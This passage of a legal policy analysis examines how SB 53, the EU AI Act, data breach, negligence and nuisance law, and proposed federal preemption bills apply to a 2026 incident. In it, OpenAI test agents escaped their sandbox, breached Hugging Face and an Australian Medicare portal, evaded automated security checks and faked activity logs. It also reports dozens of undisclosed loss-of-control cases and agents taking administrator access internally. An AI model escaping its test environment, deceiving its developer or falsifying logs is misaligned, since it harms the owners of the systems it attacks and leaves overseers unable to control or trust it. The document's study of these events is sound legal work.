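| SB 53, incident report | OpenAI | Doubtful |
| SB 53, following its own published framework | OpenAI | Yes, and OpenAI may have broken it |
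| New York and Illinois frontier laws | OpenAI | No, they take effect in 2027 |
| EU AI Act, incident report | OpenAI | Doubtful |
| Computer crime law | OpenAI or its staff | Probably not, without intent |
| Data breach law | Hugging Face and its customers | Only if the data included personal information |
| Negligence law | OpenAI | Possibly, but Hugging Face's losses may not qualify |
| Consumer protection and public nuisance law | OpenAI | California has sued |

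SB 53 requires developers to report any "critical safety incident", a term New York and Illinois define the same way. Arnold and Llerena explain that three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, such as an injury or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to produce that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

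KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats the exception for evaluations as decisive. Arnold and Llerena's reading fits the wording better, because OpenAI had designed the test to make the agents hack in a controlled environment, not to make them deceive OpenAI and attack a real company. In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether any deception had occurred. The evidence of deception became stronger in August, when an independent assessment by the research groups METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had evaded automated security checks at both companies, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Mission Local adds that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs.

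That leaves the question of catastrophic risk. OpenAI could argue that the agents injured nobody and did limited damage, and California could answer that a much larger disaster might begin with hundreds of unsupervised agents attacking a company. Arnold and Llerena object to making a report depend on questions like these, because officials often need the report to answer them.

OpenAI's published framework offers a stronger basis for a case under SB 53, because the law requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the models appeared to have reached the danger level OpenAI's policies call "critical", at which the company had promised to pause development. If they were right and OpenAI continued development, California could seek a penalty without proving that anyone was hurt. General law might treat the same promise as misleading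 advertising, but SB 53 makes it enforceable even if no customer relied on it. Such cases are still hard to prove. In February a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 with an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied.

In the EU, the outcome depends partly on which model caused the break-in. The agents used both GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and an unreleased research model. According to The Next Web, OpenAI said the research model was the main cause, which would put most of the incident outside Article 55 on the narrow reading. The AI Office could still argue that GPT-5.6 Sol took part, if it was already on the EU market. The code of practice would then have given OpenAI five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The AI Office could not have fined OpenAI at the time for missing the deadline, because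 its enforcement powers began on 2 August.

Criminal law is a poor fit because it usually depends on what a person intended. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had done the same thing deliberately, it would probably have violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. The Act's offences generally require someone to intentionally access a computer without permission. OpenAI's staff told the agents to hack, but only within the test. Prosecutors would have a much better case if staff had known that the agents were outside the test and let them continue, but carelessly missing the warning signs would not be enough.

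Data breach law puts the duty to notify on the organization whose data was breached. The agents accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If one of them held a European clinic's patient records, Hugging Face would have had to tell the clinic without undue delay, and the clinic would normally have had 72 hours to notify its data protection authority. OpenAI, whose agents took the data, would have had no duty to notify under these rules unless it was legally responsible for the data. OpenAI might have broken the GDPR by obtaining the records, but it is doubtful whether that law covers a test run in the United States.

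Hugging Face could sue for negligence, since OpenAI arguably should have foreseen that agents built to hack might escape. Recovering its losses would be harder. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court refused to compensate local businesses for income they lost after a huge gas leak, because the leak had not injured anyone at those businesses or damaged their property. Hugging Face would have to show that the agents damaged its systems, not just that it spent money investigating them. The EU's new Product Liability Directive would not help, because companies cannot claim compensation under it.

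### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two general laws in its heading. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The public nuisance provisions, which date from 1872, let the state stop conduct that interferes with rights the whole community shares.

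Bonta alleges that OpenAI promised secure and closely monitored testing, removed safeguards from its experimental models, and then missed or ignored signs that the agents had escaped. These allegations can support a claim of unfair or fraudulent practice without any AI statute. The ban on "unlawful" practices also lets the state rely on breaches of other laws. Those could include SB 53, though the complaint's introduction does not mention it.

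The general law also allows different remedies. Bonta wants court orders that would make OpenAI change how it tests models, which could protect the public more than a fine. The state is also asking for any profits OpenAI made from the alleged violations, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The $2,500 is far less than SB 53's maximum penalty, but courts can count many violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, mostly by counting each misleading marketing communication as a separate violation. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the state also wants damages, but the complaint's title does not list them. Hugging Face would have to bring its own claim to recover its losses.

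OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This reply may help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry, but it is a weaker answer to the claim that OpenAI misled the public about those precautions.

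The nuisance claim is harder to predict. In 2017 a California appeals court held paint makers liable for promoting lead paint for homes when they knew it was dangerous, but in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to extend nuisance law to the marketing of opioid painkillers. Bonta's claim is closer to a traditional nuisance, such as a factory that pollutes a river, because it concerns a dangerous activity more than a product on sale. California would still have to show that a threat to computers in general interferes with a public right.

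States without a frontier AI statute can still use general law. Fifteen attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records because it may have violated state and federal law, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). MLex's *OpenAI facing investigation by Alabama AG into AI-driven Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Alabama has since demanded documents under its consumer protection laws.

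Private groups suing under the Unfair Competition Law, unlike the state, must have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. Four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies under the law four days before Bonta did (Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026)). They may argue that they had to divert staff to respond to the danger, a type of loss that California's Supreme Court accepted in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023).

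The Great American AI Act would probably not stop Bonta's lawsuit, because it exempts laws of general applicability. OpenAI could argue that an order governing how it tests its models regulates AI development in practice, and cite the Honda airbag case, where a saving clause failed to protect an ordinary negligence claim. That argument is weaker here than in Honda because the draft's exemption expressly covers general laws as well as common-law remedies. If California relied on SB 53 to show an unlawful practice, the Act would be much more likely to block that part of its case.

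The FRONTIER Act, the narrower House bill that followed, would be more of a problem for some of the orders California might seek. A court could probably still order OpenAI to isolate its tests from the internet. But an order to report every future escape to the state might be preempted, because the bill would bar new state obligations in three areas, including incident reporting.

### The Australian Medicare portal

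In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not find out until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

The data breach scheme in Australian privacy law requires organisations to report breaches of data they hold, but only if the breach is likely to cause serious harm. An agency that hasn't noticed an intrusion can't report it. OpenAI knew more about its agents than the agency did, but as the intruder it had no duty under the scheme to tell anyone. SB 53 would not have filled this gap even if the incident had met its definition, because it requires developers to report to California's emergency office but does not require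 them to warn the computer's owner.

Hugging Face was in a better position because it detected the intrusion itself. Saunders, in *AIPolitics 25*, dates the break-in to 11–13 July and Hugging Face's public announcement to 16 July. OpenAI's staff found clues in their own logs on the weekend of 18–19 July, and the company told the public on 21 July. Bonta's complaint instead says that, by OpenAI's account, the company learned of the attack from Hugging Face. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 19 July, New York's 72-hour deadline would have expired on 22 July and California's 15-day deadline on 3 August, so neither would have made OpenAI disclose it sooner, even if the incident had qualified.

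A reporting deadline might have made a large difference in Australia, but only if OpenAI had known about the breach for some time. If the deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, a company that rarely checks its logs has more time to report than one that checks them every hour. A duty to monitor the agents may therefore matter more to the owner of a hacked database than the length of the reporting deadline. SB 53 leaves most monitoring details to each developer's framework.

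Neither case involves a protective gap, because no AI law removed a duty that Australia or Hugging Face could have relied on before. General law never required the operator of an AI agent to warn the people the agent had hacked.

### Escapes that nobody has to report

Many incidents never affect an outside company. According to Xinhua, the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 cases in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Bonta's office got that number through an investigation and subpoenas under its general powers, not from SB 53's incident reports. The complaint also alleges that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. Because this access injured nobody, SB 53 would not require OpenAI to report it unless the agents deceived the company in a way that showed a greater catastrophic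 risk.

OpenAI has asked California to change the law so that developers monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. OpenAI would define these incidents as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This definition would cover the Hugging Face incident, and probably the Medicare portal incident if the information there was confidential, but not agents that take over the developer's own systems. OpenAI separately wants stronger protection against models that get around internal security. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that SB 1047, the stricter bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered the July incident.

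The FRONTIER Act could prevent California from making the reporting part of this change. If Congress passed the bill first, it would preempt a new state duty to report escapes during testing, even though a developer had asked for that duty. The bill also requires developers to report critical incidents, but this would help only if its definition of those incidents covered escapes that injure nobody. If California acted first, it could argue that the bill's bar on "new" obligations did not apply. If that argument failed and the federal definition was as narrow as SB 53's is now, the bill would open a protective gap, because developers would no longer have to report such escapes to anyone.

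## Drafting techniques that prevent or create gaps

Whether the FRONTIER Act would open a gap in incident reporting depends on a few words in one section of the bill. Lawmakers have written similar clauses for decades in car safety, health privacy, credit and railway law, and courts have exposed many weaknesses in those clauses.

### Saving clauses

The saving clause in *Geier*, the Honda airbag case, seemed to protect injury claims completely. It said that complying with a federal car safety standard "does not exempt any person from any liability under common law". The same statute barred states from setting safety standards that differed from the federal ones. The Supreme Court agreed with Alexis Geier that this bar did not cover injury claims, because otherwise the saving clause would have preserved almost none of them.

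Geier lost at the next step, where the majority held that the clause left ordinary conflict preemption in force, so a claim still failed if it obstructed a federal aim. In this case, the Department of Transportation wanted manufacturers to try several kinds of automatic restraints, which it had phased in starting with 10% of new cars. Justice John Paul Stevens objected in dissent that the majority had relied on the regulation's history and commentary instead of its text.

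*Williamson v. Mazda* (2011) narrowed this gap. A passenger wearing a lap-only seat belt had died, and the federal standard let Mazda choose between that belt and a safer one. The Court unanimously allowed her family's claim because regulators had offered the choice mainly to save money, not to encourage variety. An injury claim can therefore depend on why regulators, many years earlier, gave manufacturers a choice.

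A federal AI law that lets developers choose how to reduce catastrophic risks would give them an argument like Honda's. Congress could rule out that argument by adding that a state claim fails only if nobody could obey both laws. The Controlled Substances Act, the main US drug law, comes close to this by displacing state law only where the two "cannot consistently stand together". A California appeals court held in 2008 that this wording excludes preemption based on obstruction, but in 2010 Oregon's Supreme Court found part of the state's medical marijuana law preempted for obstructing the federal ban.

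A saving clause may also cover too little of the statute. The one in section 9 of the FRONTIER Act begins "Nothing in this section", so it protects general state law only from section 9 and not from section 5, which gives licensed auditors immunity from claims over any catastrophe involving a model they assessed. The only exception is for deaths and serious injuries caused by an auditor's wilful misconduct, which victims must prove by clear and convincing evidence.

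If an auditor carelessly approved a model that later helped someone poison sixty people, the victims could sue the developer but not the auditor, which would be a protective gap. Supporters of this limit on liability could reply that few firms would audit frontier models if one disaster might bankrupt them, and that a careless auditor can still lose its licence.

### Floors

HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, generally overrides state rules that conflict with it, but not privacy rules that are "more stringent". A state rule qualifies if, for example, it gives patients greater access to their records. HIPAA normally gives a hospital 30 days to provide copies, but a hospital in California must meet the state's 15-day deadline.

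States can also add remedies. HIPAA gives patients no right to sue, but in *Byrne v. Avery Center* (2014) Connecticut's Supreme Court allowed a patient's negligence claim against her clinic. She had asked the clinic not to release her records to a certain man. When he subpoenaed them, the clinic sent them to the court without telling her.

A floor works well when one rule is plainly stricter than another, but less well when two protections conflict. A state might forbid hospitals to use data on patients' ethnicity, which is stricter as a privacy rule but would stop a hospital from testing its diagnostic software for racial bias. A floor for AI would have to state which interest counts when judging which rule is stricter. Companies that operate nationally would also have to compare their duties state by state.

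### Preemption that matches federal duties

The US Fair Credit Reporting Act preempts state law in both broad and narrow terms. For some of its provisions, states may not regulate "any subject matter regulated under" them. For others, mostly about identity theft, preemption covers only "the conduct required by the specific provisions". One of these narrower provisions bars shops from printing more than the last five digits of a card number on the customer's receipt. California applies the same limit to the shop's copy. Its rule should survive under the narrow wording, because the federal provision requires nothing for that copy. Under the broad wording, a shop could argue that California's rule is preempted because federal law already regulates card numbers on receipts.

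The narrow form is close to what Bullock calls one-to-one preemption, in which a state duty is preempted only where a matching federal duty exists. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes section 9 of the FRONTIER Act similarly, as matching preemption to "the governance functions the Act occupies". But section 9 lists subjects instead of duties, and it protects any company that trains an AI model, while the bill's duties apply only to frontier developers.

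The bill's definitions partly fix this mismatch. A biotechnology company might train a small model to design proteins, including toxic ones. If a state required the company to publish its safety measures, the company might object that section 9 reserves disclosures about catastrophic risk to Congress. The state could answer that the bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk from a frontier model, and the company's model is not one. That answer seems right, but it depends on a definition that appears seven sections earlier than the clause.

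One-to-one preemption also requires someone to decide what counts as a match. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the Great American AI Act would give developers 15 days to report most incidents, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. If these count as the same duty, the federal deadline would replace the state ones, and New York's officials could wait 12 days longer for a report. But if a different deadline makes the duties different, federal law would displace almost nothing.

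### The equivalence test in Article 2(13)

In 2026, the European Union added Article 2(13) to the AI Act. It lets the duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 yield to the product laws in Section A of Annex I, such as those on medical devices, toys and lifts. Those duties fall mainly on the companies that make and sell high-risk systems. A hospital's duties as a deployer stay in place, as do the duties to monitor systems after sale and report serious incidents. Article 2(13) does not cover machinery, which is no longer in Section A.

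Under condition (a), the product law must give "an equivalent or higher level of protection of health, safety or fundamental rights". Article 9 of the AI Act requires the maker of software that reads heart scans, for example, to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Device law also requires risk management, but mainly for clinical safety and performance. The maker might argue from the word "or" that equal protection of safety is enough. The better reading compares the product law with everything the particular AI Act duty protects, because the condition ends "as the requirement or obligation concerned". If the software is less accurate for women, device law should cover the danger to their health, but the Commission would still have to consider whether device law also addresses discrimination.

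Condition (b) is that limiting the duty must not reduce the "overall level of protection" under the AI Act. The Act's duties support one another. For example, equality bodies can ask for documents that companies keep under the Act. If the software's maker kept equally good documents under device law instead, it might satisfy condition (a), but an equality body could lose its right to see them, which condition (b) should prevent.

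The word "overall" could also allow trade-offs, such as weaker documentation in return for stricter testing. Condition (a) rules out most of these because it applies to each duty separately. Recital 5 of the European Union's amendment also omits "overall" and requires that the level of protection not fall.

The Commission, rather than the manufacturer, decides whether a product law is equivalent. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must adopt delegated acts that specify the systems, the duties, and the conditions and scope of each limitation. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend this period by another three. An act adopted on the last day might not take effect until February 2028, six months before the high-risk duties start for these products.

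Article 2(13) gives no method for measuring equivalence and requires no independent opinion. EU courts usually defer to the Commission on technical questions. A patients' group would struggle to show the direct concern needed to challenge a delegated act in those courts, so it would probably have to raise the matter in a national case.

If the Commission is late, however, the AI Act's duties apply in full. Delay therefore costs manufacturers money without reducing protection for patients, whereas a late act on machinery would leave workers without the new AI rules. The more serious weakness is that a limitation doesn't end automatically if the product law later becomes weaker, as device law may. The Commission would have to notice the change and amend its act. California's SB 53 avoids this problem by requiring officials to withdraw a federal standard's designation once the standard is no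 longer equivalent.

### Keeping the old rule until the new one applies

The US railway safety statute lets states keep their own rules until the federal government issues one "covering the subject matter". In *CSX Transportation v. Easterwood* (1993), a train had killed a truck driver at a level crossing in Georgia. His widow claimed that the train was going too fast and that the crossing lacked proper warnings. The Supreme Court held that federal speed limits displaced the speed claim. The federal rules on warning devices applied only to crossings improved with federal money, so state law still governed this one and the warnings claim survived.

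But the replacement may lack a remedy. In 2002 a derailment in Minot, North Dakota, released ammonia that killed one person and injured hundreds. A federal judge dismissed residents' claims because federal rules covered track inspection, although those rules gave victims no right to sue. In 2007 Congress amended the statute to let people sue railways that break federal rules, and backdated the change to the day of the derailment. A well-drafted clause would keep the old remedy until a new one exists.

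The FRONTIER Act's ban on state rules has no such delay. If a new Congress passed the same text on 1 March 2027, the ban would start that day, but developers would not have to publish a safety framework or undergo a compliance audit until 1 March 2028. Americans for Responsible Innovation also objects that the federal market for private safety assessors will take years to set up. SB 53 would apply in the meantime only if the ban on "new" obligations did not cover its existing duties.

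Section 8 of the same bill is better timed, because its new power and its limit on existing powers would begin together. It would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and would stop officials from using any other power for that purpose unless a statute expressly refers to section 8. An emergency order would need stated reasons, and a provisional one would lapse within 45 days. Officials could still avoid this limit on their other powers by citing a different purpose. The letter that shut down Fable 5, for example, relied on the risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain it.

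End dates can also create gaps. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) points out that the draft's transparency and audit duties and its preemption of state law would all expire after three years. If Congress renewed only the preemption, developers would have neither state nor federal duties on these matters. One sentence in the draft could prevent this by ending the preemption whenever the federal duties end.

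### Lists of duties that later rules must include

When legislators leave the details of a replacement to secondary legislation, they can list the duties it must contain. The machinery clause does this and requires the new rules to ensure that the listed requirements "are reflected", so a member state could ask the Court of Justice to annul an act that left one out. In aviation, the Commission need only take requirements "into account", so a court could do little more than check that it had considered them.

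A list of the duties that still apply protects only what its drafters remembered to include. The machinery list omits suppliers' duty to cooperate and the factory's own duties, so those duties no longer apply. Article 2(13) instead lists the duties that may be set aside and leaves the rest in force, so an oversight by the drafter causes duplication rather than a gap.

### Gap-filling clauses and partial exemptions

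The General Product Safety Regulation applies only to risks that more specific EU safety law does not cover, and a recital of the AI Act calls it a safety net for products whose AI is not high-risk. One such product might be a wireless device that identifies wild mushrooms from photographs. Radio equipment law covers its transmitter and battery, so the general regulation covers the risk that it labels a poisonous mushroom edible.

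The gadget's maker could argue that the safety-net law does not apply, because radio equipment law also contains a general requirement to protect health and safety. If a court agreed, that general requirement, which includes no test for mushrooms, would displace the only law that could supply one. Legislators can make this outcome less likely by drafting the safety-net law to yield only to a concrete requirement that covers the same risk. Article 86 of the AI Act, the right to an explanation, has a similar weakness because it can yield to a right that people cannot use in practice.

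Under a partial exemption, the broader law does not apply to the extent that another law governs an activity. California's consumer privacy law, for example, exempts information that is subject to the federal financial privacy law, but not the banks that hold it. A bank's loan files are therefore exempt, but the data its hiring software uses about job applicants are not. Borrowers can still sue over certain breaches of the exempt data.

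Exempting only data "subject to" the federal law on how banks share customers' information is safer than exempting whole banks, but "subject to" is a loose test. The federal law doesn't require banks to explain an automated refusal, so if California's rules on automated decisions don't apply to the loan file, the borrower gets no explanation under either law. An exemption should depend on whether the other law imposes a duty on the same matter. Companies would then have more work separating exempt from non-exempt data, particularly where one system uses both.

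### Duties to share information and refer cases

Even when the right law applies, the authority that enforces it may not know about the case. Under the amended Article 75 of the AI Act, providers supervised by the AI Office report serious incidents to it, and it must promptly pass the information to the authority in the country where the provider or its representative is based. If an American company has its representative in Dublin and its system harms someone in Lisbon, the Irish authority gets the report, but this provision does not require the AI Office to tell the Portuguese authority.

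Under the FRONTIER Act, an auditor "may refer" ordinary violations to federal and state attorneys general, but must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary has no deadline for responding. A referral duty is much more useful if the recipient may use the evidence under its own law and must act or give reasons by a fixed date, as the AI Office must within four months of a formal request.

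### How the techniques compare

The ratings in the table are judgements, and they assume competent drafting.

| Technique | Coverage of harms | Legal certainty | Cost to companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving clause | High, if it also limits conflict preemption | Low | High, because the old duties remain |
| Floor | High | Medium | High, because states can add duties |
| One-to-one preemption | High where federal law has no matching duty | Medium | Medium |
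| Equivalence test | High, if someone repeats the comparison when laws change | Low before the decision, high afterwards | Low once a duty yields |
| Delayed displacement | High during the changeover | High, if tied to a date | Low |
| List of duties to carry over | Medium, because omissions disappear | High | Low |
| Gap-filling clause | High on paper | Low | Medium |
| Partial exemption | Medium | Medium | Medium, because companies must sort their activities |
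| Duty to share and refer | Creates no new rights but helps people use existing ones | Medium | Very low |

Delayed displacement gives the most protection for its cost, because companies face overlapping duties only briefly, if at all. Floors and saving clauses protect against more harms, including unforeseen ones, but companies pay for that protection every year.

### Redrafting the federal ban on state AI laws

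The Great American AI Act's ban on state laws "specifically regulating" AI development shows how much a few words can matter. The summary from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte instead describes laws "specifically targeting" development. That is narrower, because a law can regulate something in effect without targeting it. A one-to-one version could read:

> (1) A State may not enforce a requirement against a developer to the extent that this Act requires the same developer to take the same action against the same risk. A different deadline or format does not make it a different action.
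>
> (2) Paragraph (1) applies only while the developer has to comply with the federal requirement.
>
> (3) A State may require a copy of any report that a developer makes under this Act.
>
> (4) This Act does not displace a claim for injury or loss under State law unless nobody could comply with both this Act and the State law.

The next table applies both versions to California's SB 53 and AB 2013 and to Texas's TRAIGA.

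| State requirement | Original clause | Redrafted clause |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53: publish a safety framework | Falls at once | Falls when the federal duty starts |
| SB 53: report a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows greater catastrophic risk | Falls | Survives |
| SB 53: no retaliation against staff who report lawful but dangerous work | Uncertain | Survives |
| AB 2013: publish a summary of training data | Falls | Survives |
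| TRAIGA: do not develop systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material | Falls | Survives |

According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the state laws count the deception in the second row as a critical safety incident, but the federal draft does not. Under the original clause, California's reporting duty would end and no federal duty would replace it. The later FRONTIER Act restores deception to the definition. It also covers any loss of control over a frontier model, whether or not anyone is hurt, so its reporting duty should cover some escapes that SB 53 leaves out.

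Even under the redraft, New York would lose its 72-hour rule for incidents that the federal duty covers, because differences in deadlines don't count under paragraph (1). If such differences counted, states could keep almost any duty by changing a detail, and developers would gain little from a federal law.

Developers would get uniform rules on safety frameworks, audits and most incident reports, but not on AI development in general. Texas could keep its ban, California could still require training-data summaries, and other states could add duties wherever Congress had not. The strictest state might therefore still decide how developers train their models.

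Small companies would bear much of this cost. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) objects that AB 2013 has no size threshold, so start-ups and open-source developers have to comply. Writing one summary is not a great burden, but writing ten in different formats for ten states would be. The same document predicts that the original clause would displace part of SB 942, a Californian law on watermarking AI-generated images, audio and video, in favour of voluntary federal standards. SB 942 would also survive under the redraft.

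The sponsors argue for uniformity partly on the grounds of protection, writing in an article that DLA Piper quotes that "protections that depend on your zip code are not enough". This is a good argument for federal duties, but it doesn't justify removing Californians' protections where Congress provides no replacement. Under the redraft, Congress would have to decide openly which protections people should lose. It could still displace AB 2013 by enacting a federal duty to summarise training data. It could also exempt small developers from that duty, but their state duties would survive unless Congress voted to remove those too.

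### Litigation, or a single law

Companies can object that every saving clause adds something to argue about. LawAI, a legal research institute, finds very little agreement among experts on what "generally applicable" means in proposals to preempt state AI laws. The redraft would also cause disputes, over what counts as "the same action". Litigation also favours parties that can afford it, especially if a judge suspends the state's rule while the case is pending.

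Broad preemption also produces lawsuits. Geier and Honda litigated because the statute did not explain how its saving clause related to conflict preemption, and a shorter statute would not have answered that question. Congress would do more to prevent litigation by being precise. It could list in a schedule the state provisions it intends to displace, which would settle the position of SB 53 without a court case. For future state laws, it could follow the hazardous materials transportation statute, which lets companies and states ask the Department of Transportation whether federal law preempts a particular state requirement. The department's answer comes sooner than a court's would, and courts can still review it.

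In their study for the European Parliament, Graux and colleagues favour a more ambitious long-term solution of consolidating the EU's digital laws into a simpler and more coherent framework. One set of definitions and one risk assessment would remove many of the boundaries between laws where duties get lost. A small software maker, or someone harmed by its product, could then find the maker's duties in one place.

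Consolidation would be risky, however, because it would reopen every existing protection to negotiation at once. The proposal to amend the GDPR alone is already contentious. The EU has a codification procedure that merges laws without changing their substance, but it would preserve the mismatches that Graux and colleagues want to remove. A merger that changed the substance would need the same safeguards as a smaller reform, above all a rule that each old duty and remedy stays in force until its replacement applies.
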